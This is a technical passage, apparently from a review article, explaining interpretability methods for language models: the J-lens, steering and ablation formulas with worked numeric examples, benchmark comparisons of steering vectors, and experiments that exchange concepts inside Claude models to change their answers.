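To do so, it measures how a small change to the hidden state at layer ℓ and token t would affect the final state at the same token or a later one, t′. These sensitivities form a matrix called the Jacobian, with one row for each entry of the final state and one column for each entry of the earlier state. The matrix differs from text to text because the layers are not linear. The method, which comes from *Verbalizable Representations*, therefore takes an average over a thousand texts and all pairs of tokens in them:

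J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying a hidden state by J_ℓ stands in for all the remaining layers. The usual last steps then give a score for every token in the vocabulary:

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h))

The J-lens vectors at layer ℓ are the rows of W J_ℓ, one for each token. For example, suppose that the states have two entries, that the row of W for "Rugby" is (1, 0), and that

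J = ( 0 2 )
  ( 1 0 )

The J-lens vector for "Rugby" is then (1, 0) J = (0, 2). Its dot product with a state h = (3, 4) is 8, the same result as calculating J h = (8, 3) and then applying the row of W. The way to make the model say "Rugby" is to increase the second entry at this layer, although the first entry matters at the end of the model.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to the middle layers. This is the same as setting J to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and in the example it would give "Rugby" a score of 3. The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers, but the logit lens becomes less reliable in earlier layers. The tuned lens has a matrix for each layer, but each matrix is trained to predict the model's final output. The tuned lens therefore tends to show the answer and skip any unspoken intermediate step the model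 has to work out.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face website, compares the J-lens and the logit lens on a 34-layer Gemma model, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" was the top token from layer 22 to layer 24 with the J-lens, while "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26 with the logit lens.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the hidden state has entries, so one could build almost any state from the full set of J-lens vectors. The J-space therefore includes only the states one can build by adding up at most k of these vectors, in non-negative amounts. The limit k is usually 25 or less, because only about that many vectors are clearly active at once. If one state needs 25 of the vectors and another needs 25 different ones, their sum will generally lie outside the J-space, so the J-space is not a flat subspace. The J-space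 part of a hidden state accounts for at most a tenth of the variance, and the median for the "Tell me about" vectors is only 6 to 7 percent, but this part matters most when the model has to name the concept.

Each vector belongs to a single token, so a concept that takes more than one token, such as "metric space", has no vector of its own. Averaging over texts also leaves out effects that depend on context, and the lens can miss information that the model uses but is not ready to output as words.

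### Good detectors that steer poorly

AxBench tested most of these recipes, though not the later J-lens, on the same 500 concepts in two Gemma models. The detection score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. To test steering, Wu and colleagues added the vector while the model answered everyday instructions. Another language model, acting as judge, rated the presence of the concept, the relevance of the answer and its fluency, each from 0 to 2. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

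| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained only to write | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Vector trained to detect and write (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

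The difference of means and the probe detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well, which agrees with what Sadeghi and Becker found. In the two SAE rows, choosing the feature that best detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. High detection scores are also easier to get than they seem, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

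Later work has improved the steering scores considerably. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that trained "shift adapters" come within 6 percent of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, on the same 500 concepts, so the vector trained only to write may have failed because of how Wu and colleagues trained it. Xenos and colleagues' filtered vectors scored 0.84 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.48 for a plain difference of means and 1.03 for prompting. These scores are not comparable with the table because Xenos and colleagues used 50 of the concepts and a different judge. On emotions, personality traits and truthfulness, their vectors beat prompting in all three models.

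Jørgensen and Hansen defended SAEs. They matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, these features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA, but less well than prompting. I don't think this fully answers AxBench, which fixed the concepts first and then looked for features. Because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, their results show that some features steer well, but not that an SAE has a good feature for any concept a user might choose.

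In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example of a vector that detects a concept but fails to steer it. They asked a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A difference of means separated the two kinds of question perfectly (AUC 1.000), but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. Its cosine with a direction that does produce refusals was −0.06. A second detector, built from the unembedding rows of cautious openers like "Unfortunately", separated the questions about equally well, but its cosine was only 0.11 with the first detector and 0.12 with the refusal direction. So a concept can have many reading vectors that have little in common.

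*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found a similar separation among the individual entries of the hidden state. How well an entry detected a concept was almost unrelated to how well it wrote that concept, with rank correlations of 0.01 to 0.11.

### Reading and writing mathematics

Gangloff's November 2026 study examines this gap in mathematics, where definitions settle how concepts are related. Each experiment uses a different subset of 201 concepts, which range from groups and metric spaces to proof by induction. A Llama model wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept. The prompt told it not to name the concept, but 38 percent of the texts did. A concept's reading vector is the centred average of the states at the last token of its texts. The main experiments used two DeepSeek reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

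Steering with these vectors worked only within a narrow range of strengths. Weaker steering had no effect, and stronger steering made the text incoherent. Gangloff took twelve pairs, each made up of a concept and its "parent", a more general concept directly above it, and added or subtracted the parent's vector while the model wrote about the narrower concept. Gangloff then ran the text through the unsteered model and calculated how much of the parent the model's hidden states contained. In the larger model, this amount followed the steering only at strengths between 0.15 and 0.55 of a typical hidden state's length. In the smaller model, the range started at 0.24 for subtracting and 0.36 for adding.

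Even inside the window, steering hardly changed the text. On prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?", steering at a strength of 0.55 raised the measured amount of the concept by 0.21 standard deviations, but a judge noticed no difference. The judge did notice when a single sentence about the concept was inserted without naming it, though this raised the amount by only 0.15. Steering had a visible effect only where the concept was already relevant. There, at the same strength, adding the parent's vector raised the frequency of the parent's name from 0.51 to 0.73 per hundred words, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.33.

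The likely reason is that the reading and writing vectors are nearly perpendicular. Gangloff's writing vector is essentially the J-lens vector for the concept's name, scaled to length 1. For the 15 mathematical concepts whose names are single tokens, its cosine with the reading vector lay between −0.08 and +0.11, with medians of +0.02 and +0.01 in the two models. Two random directions would have a cosine of about ±0.015. For 43 emotions, the average cosines were +0.06 and +0.09.

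Even the emotion vectors are thus at least 84 degrees from their writing vectors on average. Adding a reading vector at strength α moves the state along the writing vector by only α times the cosine of the angle between them. With a cosine of 0.06 to 0.09, the reading vector must be 11 to 18 times as long as the writing vector to promote the name equally. With a cosine of 0.01 to 0.02, it must be 50 to 100 times as long, and the text would become incoherent well before that.

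To check this, Gangloff ranked all tokens by how much each vector raised their probability. The writing vectors put the concept's name at a median rank of 1. The reading vectors of emotions put it between 20 and 60, and those of technical mathematical concepts between 1,500 and 29,000. Gangloff suggests that the next word of an emotional text often reflects the text's tone, while the next word of a mathematical text is often a connecting word that would fit any concept.

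Galeone and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that such a cosine does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered. Adding one direction stopped their model from wrapping its output in code formatting, yet that direction was nearly at right angles to a separately built detector of the formatting. The two results are compatible. Gangloff's writing vector is defined as the direction that most raises a name's score, so the cosine almost has to predict how far the name rises. Galeone and colleagues were trying to predict a whole behaviour, which may depend on much more than one token.

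Writing vectors are also poor at detecting concepts. Gangloff tested whether the writing vector could be used to detect that a concept's name was 64 tokens away in reasoning texts by the 7-billion-parameter model. It distinguished these positions from earlier parts of the same text with an AUC of only 0.59. Removing the vector while the model wrote made the name much rarer, but the model still expressed the idea in other words.

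### Closeness without direction

Gangloff also tested whether the reading vectors reflect the relations between concepts. In the inclusion graph, an arrow runs from one structure to another if every example of the first is an example of the second. Every field is a ring, for instance, but not the reverse. The test covers 97 structures and 520 pairs in which the second includes the first, directly or through intermediate steps. For each pair, Gangloff measured how high texts about the first concept score on the second concept's vector, as a fraction of what the second concept's own texts score.

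This fraction fell steadily with distance in the graph. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.42 for pairs three steps apart and 0.26 for pairs five steps apart, so the vectors reflect how close two concepts are. But unrelated structures scored about as high as structures at the same distance where one includes the other. The fraction also didn't reliably show the direction of inclusion. A text about fields is also about rings, so the fraction should be higher from field to ring than from ring to field. It was higher in the expected direction for only 54 to 59 percent of pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

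Part of this failure follows from the geometry. The dot product of two vectors is the same in either order, so the two fractions can differ only if the vectors differ in length. The test could therefore have succeeded only if more general concepts tended to have shorter vectors. Word counts also explain the part that did work. Vectors built from word counts showed the same decline with distance, and the decline disappeared from the model's vectors once Gangloff removed what the word counts predicted.

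Adding the same requirement to different mathematical definitions did not change the concepts' vectors in a consistent direction. For example, a group is a monoid in which every element has an inverse, so the steps from "monoid" to "group" and from "semiring" to "ring" both add inverses. The average cosine between steps that add the same requirement was only 0.03 to 0.06.

The models nevertheless represent the missing information. Gangloff trained a probe on statements of the form "x is a c" and tested it on structures that were not in its training data. It had to classify the symmetric group S₃, for example, as a group but not an abelian (commutative) one. Its AUC was about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger. The reading vector for "abelian group" scored texts about S₃ higher than texts about the integers, which do form an abelian group. S₃ is the standard first example of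 a non-commutative group, so texts about it discuss commutativity a lot. The reading vectors for structures also gave "ℤ is not a field" about the same score as "ℤ is a field".

A different average recovered much of the information. Gangloff asked the models questions such as "Is x a field?", recorded the state at the name of the object x, and subtracted the average for objects that are not fields from the average for those that are. On objects left out of the averages, this vector had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.89, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 for the original method. Reading only the last token of each text probably also weakened the original vectors. Averaging over all tokens raised their scores for distinguishing concepts from at most 0.79 to at least 0.95. Gangloff steered with the last-token vectors, so better ones might steer more strongly.

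## What operations can be applied to a concept's vector?

An experimenter who has a vector for a concept can add it to a hidden state, remove it, turn the state towards it or exchange it for another concept's vector. The same made-up numbers will do for all of these:

- h = (3, 1, 2) is the hidden state.
- s = (1, 0, 0) is the vector for Soccer, the source of the exchange.
- t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) is the vector for Rugby, its target.

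Both concept vectors have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6. The third entry of h stands for everything in the state unrelated to sport. At the start, h · s is 3 and h · t is 2.6.

### Adding and subtracting

Steering adds a multiple of a vector v:

h′ = h + αv

Adding 2t gives (4.2, 2.6, 2). The dot product with t rises by 2, to 4.6, and the dot product with s rises from 3 to 4.2 because s and t overlap. The part of the state at right angles to t doesn't change. If the experimenter adds the same vector to many states, the differences between them stay the same.

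However, the next layer normalises the state before using it, and the addition has lengthened h from 3.74 to 5.33. Scaled back to its old length, the new state is about (2.95, 1.83, 1.40). The third entry is now 30 percent smaller, although the addition itself did not change it.

Subtracting is the same operation with a negative α. Its weakness is that the right amount to subtract depends on the state. Subtracting 3s from h would remove Soccer exactly, but subtracting 5s overshoots to (−2, 1, 2). If a state had only one unit of Soccer, even 3s would overshoot.

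Like Sadeghi and Becker, Xenos and colleagues scale the addition to the state it joins:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and v has length 1. With α = 0.5, this adds 1.87t to h, and twice as much to a state twice as long. Experiments are needed to find out how a larger α affects the text.

The idea of changing a network's output by moving along a direction predates today's language models. Ostermann and colleagues trace it to image generators of the mid-2010s, in which researchers could change a facial expression by adding a vector, and to a "sentiment neuron" that Radford and colleagues found in a text model in 2017. Researchers could control the sentiment of the text the model generated by holding that neuron at a fixed value.

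The usual reference for transformers is Turner and colleagues (2023), who called their method activation addition. They ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of hidden states from the other, and added the difference to the hidden states while the model processed a third prompt. Panickssery and colleagues (2023) averaged the difference over many pairs of prompts, which removes much of what is specific to any one prompt. They called this contrastive activation addition (CAA), and it's still the standard baseline.

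### Removing a concept

Ablation measures how much of the concept the state has and subtracts that amount:

h′ = h − (h · s)s

(If s doesn't have length 1, the amount has to be divided by s · s.) The example becomes (0, 1, 2). This operation can't overshoot, and doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. It leaves everything at right angles to s unchanged.

Rugby's vector t is not at right angles to s, so ablating Soccer also cuts the state's dot product with t from 2.6 to 0.8. Removing one concept weakens any other that overlaps with it. Moving the state to (0, 3.25, 2) instead would preserve Rugby, since h′ · s is 0 there and h′ · t is still 2.6. But that moves the state a quarter farther than plain ablation does, and a real state has thousands of other concepts to preserve.

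Overlap also causes a problem when an experimenter removes several concepts one at a time. Ablating s gives (0, 1, 2), and then ablating t gives (−0.48, 0.36, 2). This result has a dot product of −0.48 with s, so the second step partly undoes the first. Removing the whole plane that contains s and t in one step avoids this and gives (0, 0, 2). The code project *JLence*, an independent reproduction of the J-lens experiments on small open models, removes the J-lens vectors active at each token in this way.

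Zero may also be the wrong value to aim for. If ordinary texts have a dot product of about 1 with s, a state with none at all is unusual, and the model may react to that. Affine editing therefore moves the state to the average value:

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · s)s

where μ is the average state, either over all texts or over those without the concept. With μ = (1, 1, 2), the example becomes (1, 1, 2).

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is a refinement that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. For a concept that is either present or absent, let δ be the difference of means and d the detector adjusted for unrelated variation. Then

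h′ = h − [d · (h − μ) / (d · δ)] δ

The formula uses d to measure how much of the concept is in a state, then subtracts that amount along δ. Afterwards, the states of texts with the concept and texts without it have the same average, so no linear probe can predict the concept better than one that ignores the state. Among all edits of this kind that make the averages equal, LEACE changes the states least, measured by average squared distance.

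For example, let δ = t, and suppose that unrelated variation gives the first entry a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1. The detector is then (0.6/9, 0.8/1, 0), or about (0.07, 0.8, 0). The state h = (3, 1, 2) differs from μ = (1, 1, 2) only in the first entry. Affine editing removes 1.2 units of Rugby from h, while LEACE removes only 0.2, because the first entry varies so much anyway that a difference of 2 is weak evidence of Rugby. The guarantee covers only linear probes at the edited layer, so a non-linear detector or the model's later layers might still detect the concept.

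### Turning the state

Rotation changes a state's direction but keeps its length, so it avoids the shrinking that addition causes after normalisation. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) compares its method with two existing kinds of rotation.

Angular Steering rotates the state within a fixed plane. If that plane contains s and t, the rotation changes only the first two entries of h, (3, 1). Rotating them until they point along t turns h into (1.90, 2.53, 2). The third entry and the length of h stay the same, while the dot product with s falls from 3 to 1.90.

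SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, rotates the whole state towards t along the shortest arc. Halfway there, the third entry has fallen from 2 to 1.09. At the end, the state is (2.24, 2.99, 0), which contains only Rugby. SLERP therefore preserves the state's length but gradually removes its other contents, so the experimenter has to stop well short of the target.

Some other methods interpolate linearly between the original state and an edited version. For instance, going halfway to the ablated state would give (1.5, 1, 2).

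### Exchanging two concepts

The coordinate swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which applies it to J-lens vectors. It also works with any other two vectors that don't lie on the same line.

The dot products are not suitable amounts to exchange, because they count the overlap twice. Part of the 3 in h · s is really due to Rugby. The swap first finds the two numbers that rebuild the sporting part of h when multiplied by s and t. Put the two vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V, and calculate

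c = V†h

where V† is the pseudoinverse of V, the matrix that gives the best-fitting amounts. In the example, the second entry of h can come only from t, so the amount of Rugby is 1/0.8 = 1.25. That accounts for 0.75 of the first entry and leaves 2.25 for Soccer:

2.25s + 1.25t = (3, 1, 0)

So c = (2.25, 1.25). The function σ reverses the order of the two numbers, and the new state is

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

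The difference σ(c) − c is (−1, 1), so the swap subtracts one s and adds one t, which gives (2.6, 1.8, 2). The swap changes the state only within the plane of s and t, so the third entry stays the same. Because s and t are equally long, the state's length also stays at 3.74, and its dot products with s and t switch from 3 and 2.6 to 2.6 and 3. If s and t had different lengths, the state's length would generally change and the dot products would generally not switch, so the result depends on how the experimenter scales the two vectors.

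The paper also describes the exchange more loosely, as subtracting one concept and adding the other in equal amounts. Taken literally, this would give h − 3s + 3t = (1.8, 3.4, 2), a state with −0.75 of Soccer and 4.25 of Rugby. For vectors of length 1, the two descriptions agree if the state initially contains no Rugby. This may often be roughly true, because the experimenters chose replacements that were not among the model's ten most likely answers.

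A swap is a milder change than an addition or an ablation because it uses only the amounts of the two concepts already in the state. If those amounts are equal, the swap has no effect. The formula doesn't guarantee that the model will answer as if the concept had changed, so that has to be tested.

### Which tokens and which layers

Every formula so far changes one hidden state, but a model has one for each token at each layer, so the experimenter has to choose which to change.

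The swap of Soccer for Rugby covered all token positions, which matters because attention copies information between tokens, so a concept removed at one token can return from another. Function vectors, by contrast, are added only at the last token. Adding a vector can also affect text the model writes later. In one test, the experimenters told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the prompt that a thought might have been implanted in it, and added the J-lens vector for "lightning" during the user's turn. The model didn't write "lightning" at the start of its answer, but named it when it came to report the thought.

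*Improving Activation Steering*, a web page about a paper submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference, reports that steering at every token made the text less coherent from turn to turn in long conversations, even when the first answer had looked good. Prompting alone caused no such decline, so the length of the conversation wasn't the reason. To save time, a model stores what attention has computed from earlier tokens in the KV cache. According to the page, the steered states enter this cache and the model keeps reusing them.

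The choice of layers depends on the operation. Additions accumulate because the residual stream carries them forward. Adding the same vector at ten layers puts ten times as much of it into the final sum, apart from any changes this causes in the later layers' outputs. Ablations don't accumulate, but they may need to be repeated because a later layer can write the concept back. A second swap with the same vectors undoes the first, so swapping (2.6, 1.8, 2) gives (3, 1, 2) again. If the vectors are similar from layer to layer, an experimenter who swaps at several layers and wants the exchange to last has to take the amounts from an unaltered run.

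*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) steers at every layer because later layers can compensate for earlier changes. *JLence* steered in a middle band, from about a third to about two thirds of the depth (layers 9 to 19 in models with about 28 layers, and 14 to 29 in a model with 42). The strength can also peak at one layer and fall off on either side like a bell curve. Few researchers tune each layer separately. Trying ten strengths at each of 30 layers would mean 10³⁰ combinations.

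Clamping holds the amounts at chosen values c\* wherever the model might change them:

h′ = h + V(c\* − V†h)

*Verbalizable Representations* uses clamping as a control. The experimenters had split each concept's vector into a J-space part and a remainder, and the remainder had a small effect on the model's answers. To test whether this effect was direct, they clamped the concept's J-lens coordinates at every token and layer to their values from an unaltered run. In the swap experiment this eliminated the effect, so the remainder had affected the answers only by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

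### Letting the state set the strength

Apart from rotation, all the basic operations on one state have the same form:

h′ = h + (r · h + k)w

The operation writes a multiple of the vector w. The bracket sets that multiple by reading the state with r and adding a constant k. In this table, s and t have length 1.

| Operation | Reads with r | Constant k | Writes w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | α | v |
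| Ablation | −s | 0 | s |
| Affine editing | −s | μ · s | s |
| LEACE | −d / (d · δ) | (d · μ) / (d · δ) | δ |
| Coordinate swap | (s − t) / (1 − s · t) | 0 | t − s |

For the swap in the example, r · h is (3 − 2.6)/0.4 = 1, so it writes t − s once, as before.

Addition is the only one of these operations that does not depend on the state. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) keep w fixed as a direction found by a probe, and train r and k, which set the strength, at every layer on as few as ten example answers. Across eleven tasks and four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the trained strength worked better than a constant one in nearly every combination of model and task. It could also make the sentiment of one field in a structured answer more positive and that of another more negative, which a constant strength could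 not do. On several tasks it also worked when w was a random direction, although less well, so success with a trained r and k is weak evidence that w represents the concept.

### Writing the edit into the weights

Steering normally requires extra code that runs alongside the model. But the model's layers also add vectors to the residual stream, so changing what they add can have a similar effect.

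The last step of an MLP multiplies a matrix W by the activations of its neurons. If a₁, a₂, … are the activations and w₁, w₂, … the columns of W, the MLP adds

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

to the residual stream. Each neuron thus adds one fixed vector, in an amount that depends on the text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", and they report that such vectors steer about as well as trained ones.

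Replacing W with W − uuᵀW stops the MLP from writing along a unit vector u, because it removes each column's component along u. This is weaker than ablating u from the hidden state, because whatever other layers have written along u remains. Making the same change to the embedding table and to every matrix and constant that writes to the residual stream would be equivalent to ablating u everywhere.

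In a case from November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, 2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to edit Qwen3.5-0.8B to improve its performance in mathematics, without gradient training. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small model that tends to repeat a few lines until it runs out of space. Astra's edit raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

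Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the steps from Astra's logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. It recorded the hidden states and took the difference of means as u, the direction of looping. Then it changed columns of W in layers 15 and 19, out of 24:

wⱼ → wⱼ − α(u · wⱼ)u

The unedited model got about 9 percent of practice problems right. It scored 33 percent with α = 1, which removes u from every column, and 48 percent with α = 3. A random direction gave 12.5 percent. The final version used α = 6 on only the 64 columns per layer that wrote the most u during loops, and scored 55 percent.

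With α = 6, a column that used to write one unit of u writes −5 units. Suppose u is the s from the example and a column is (0.5, 0.2, 0). The edit changes the column to (−2.5, 0.2, 0). If the neuron's activation is 2, the state (3, 1, 2) now becomes (−2, 1.4, 2) instead of (4, 1.4, 2). The edit has no effect when the neuron is inactive.

Takehi and colleagues presented the result as a sign that language models will soon optimise weights by reasoning about them. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, replied that it is activation steering with a strength that depends on the current activations, and a special case of the method with a trained r. The algebra supports them. The edit changes the MLP's output by

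−6 (u · (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …)) u

where the sum runs over the edited columns, so it can only ever push along u. The strength is linear in the neurons' activations, though not in the hidden state itself, because the MLP computes those activations with a non-linear function. Wang and colleagues also improved on the edit by training the part that sets the strength. Barry found that a standard optimisation method could choose the columns and amounts in minutes instead of Astra's eight hours, with an eighth as many changed weights and about the same score.

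Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found that the edited neurons wrote 40 to 56 percent more along u in looping texts than in finished ones, so the edit pushes harder when the model is looping.

A weight edit can also act like adding a vector. Syed trained a small number of Qwen's weights on the model's own correct answers, and found that the training favoured a few nearly constant inputs to the attention output matrices of the first three layers. One had an average of 2.24 and a standard deviation of 0.18. Changing the column that such an input multiplies adds nearly the same vector at every token. To confirm this, Syed trained only four such columns, calculated the constant vector that the changes should add in each of the three layers, and added those vectors to the unedited model. On 96 problems, the original model scored 11.5 percent, the model with edited weights 42.7 percent and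 the model with added vectors 45.8 percent. The vectors did not reproduce every effect of the weight edit, since the model finished its reasoning on 57 problems with the vectors and on 69 with the edited weights.

Syed also combined Astra's edit with a larger trained edit of 139,750 weights. With up to 32,768 tokens per answer, the model scored 52.1 percent with Astra's edit alone and 45.6 percent with the trained edit alone. Adding the trained edit to Astra's at full strength lowered the score to 49.7 percent, because the model stopped reasoning too early. At half strength, the combination scored 62.2 percent.

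## What happens to a model's answers when one concept is exchanged for another?

Exchanging concepts tests a concept's vector more strictly than adding one does. Adding a vector for spiders may only make a text mention spiders more often, and someone then has to judge how large the effect is. But if the experimenter replaces the spider vector with an ant vector while the model is working out how many legs a spider has, the answer should change from 8 to 6, and any other result counts as a failure.

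Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic ran most of the experiments of this kind and published them in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They applied the coordinate swap to J-lens vectors. Each J-lens vector is the direction that, on average, most raises the model's chance of saying a particular token.

Exchanging Soccer for Rugby only required the model to name the new concept. The definition of a J-lens vector already suggests that the exchange should work. Exchanging a concept that the model uses but never says is a harder test.

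### Exchanging an unspoken step

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the model has to supply it. The J-lens showed "spider" in the model's middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" with "ant" at every token, the model's top prediction changed from "8" to "6".

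The same method changed a planned rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The J-lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Exchanging "fight" for "light" made the line end in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned rhyme was affecting the choice of earlier words.

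In another case, the model answered a Chinese prompt for the opposite of "small" with the Chinese word for "big". The J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Exchanging them for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Another prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending in A, and described the last outcome as having made the model either happy or sad. The model repeated A when described as happy and switched to B when described as sad. Swapping the vectors for repeating and switching reversed both choices.

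Because these examples might be unrepresentative, Gurnee and colleagues also tested 50 two-hop prompts, questions that require one unspoken intermediate step. They chose each replacement at random from the same category as the real intermediate, and counted a trial as a success only if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top prediction. The swap succeeded in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps with vectors from the logit lens or the tuned lens succeeded substantially less often on all three.

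Some of this was already known, at least for the spider and the couplet. *J-Space*, the explanatory article on the Hugging Face website, notes that Anthropic's earlier paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* had traced multi-step reasoning and rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues also credit Li and colleagues, who had used the logit lens to read intermediate steps the model didn't state, and had redirected its answers by changing the hidden state along the directions they found. The newer experiments test whether one exchange works for many questions, and which part of a concept's vector is responsible for the effect.

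### Does the vector already contain the answer?

The swap could produce the expected answer without changing the model's reasoning. If the vector for "spider" overlaps with the vector for "8", and "ant" overlaps with "6", then exchanging the animals also partly exchanges the numbers. The word analogies suggest the same could happen with countries. If the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus one for capitals, then replacing France with China gives roughly the vector for "Beijing", and the model doesn't have to look up China's capital.

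Gurnee and colleagues compared exchanging intermediate concepts, such as spider and ant, with exchanging the corresponding answers, 8 and 6, over different ranges of layers. If the first exchange worked only because it overlapped with the second, both should take effect at the same depth. In the median case, exchanging the intermediates took effect earlier, by about 17 percent of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

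The result is a median, so overlap may explain some individual cases. In an outside reproduction on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two exchanges worked about equally well on some prompts.

An experiment with arithmetic is more convincing. For the prompt "(4+17)\*2+7=", Sonnet 4.5 has to calculate 21, then 42, then 49. The experimenters exchanged one of these numbers or operations at a time, at every token and in the upper half of the layers. The table shows the model's top prediction after each exchange.

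| Exchange | New answer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 21 × 2 + 7 |
| 42 for 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 for 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

The second and third rows both insert 63 but lead to different answers, so the vector for 63 doesn't bring a fixed answer with it. The later layers must have carried out the remaining steps on the new number. The last row shows that an operation can also be exchanged. The model had apparently combined "times" and "2" into one concept, doubling, since no separate vector for the 2 appeared.

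However, exchanging the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect on the answer, and exchanging the final 7 had only a partial effect. The first addition seems to happen outside the J-space, the set of states one can build from a few J-lens vectors.

### One exchange for many questions

If the vector for France represents the country, replacing it with another country's vector should change the answer to any question about France. Gurnee and colleagues made the same replacement, China for France, in prompts about the country's capital, the language most people there speak, and its continent. The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. The later layers thus used the new vector as an input to retrieve different facts about China.

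The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions and four items in each category. Exchanging each item for each of the other three gave 12 trials per question, or 192 trials across the 16 questions. The right answer for the new item came first in 76 trials, or 40 percent. Doubling the strength, by subtracting twice as much of the old concept and adding twice as much of the new one, raised this to 101 trials, or 53 percent.

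*J-Space* treats these figures as real evidence that the model reuses one representation for different questions, but not as evidence of perfect control over the answer. Success rates also differed widely from the average in some categories. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country exchanges succeeded, but none of the 48 number-word exchanges did. Month and animal exchanges together succeeded in 34 of 96 trials, with months succeeding more often.

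When an exchange failed, the original answer usually still ranked first. The answer for the new item often appeared further down the ranking, which suggests that the exchange moved the hidden state in the right direction but not far enough. The double-strength results support this.

A swap can move the state too little because it only exchanges the amounts already there. If a hidden state contains 3 units of France and 0.2 of China, the swap subtracts 2.8 units of France and adds 2.8 of China. If it contains only 0.4 units of the old concept and 0.2 of the new one, the swap changes each by 0.2. Doubling the strength raises this change to 0.4, which may still have no visible effect.

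Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the old concept was present by its "workspace loading", the average cosine between its J-lens vector and the hidden states in an unaltered run. This loading predicted the success of an exchange well. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest.

Number words may have such a low loading because the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them along directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for their tokens. In the arithmetic experiment, exchanges worked for 21 and 42, which the model had calculated, but not for 4 and 17, which were in the prompt. The number words were in the prompt too, but so were the countries, so being in the prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

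### Concepts with more than one token

Each J-lens vector corresponds to a single token, so the only vector for the composer Tchaikovsky is the one for the fragment "tch". Gurnee and colleagues expect that this limitation explains some of the failed exchanges, because the model's representation of a concept may not match any single token's vector.

In an appendix they describe a partial solution called the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. The experimenters averaged the hidden states at the ends of these passages. From this average μ_w they calculated the vector

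t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ is the average for the other words, Σ describes how the states vary, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable.

This is a detector adjusted for unrelated variation, the kind of vector that Sadeghi and Becker found to steer worse than a plain difference of averages. But it detects something unusual, namely that the model is about to say the word. A result called Stein's lemma connects such a detector with the J-lens. If x follows a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ, then for any smooth function g,

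average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)

Let g be the probability that the model outputs the word next. The left side is the average effect of a small change in the state, which is roughly what the J-lens measures. The right side is roughly the template vector. For a one-dimensional example, let g(x) = 0.5 + 0.1x, where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. The slope is 0.1. The average of g(x) × x is 0.4, and dividing it by the variance also gives 0.1. Real hidden states don't follow a bell curve exactly, so the equality is only approximate for them.

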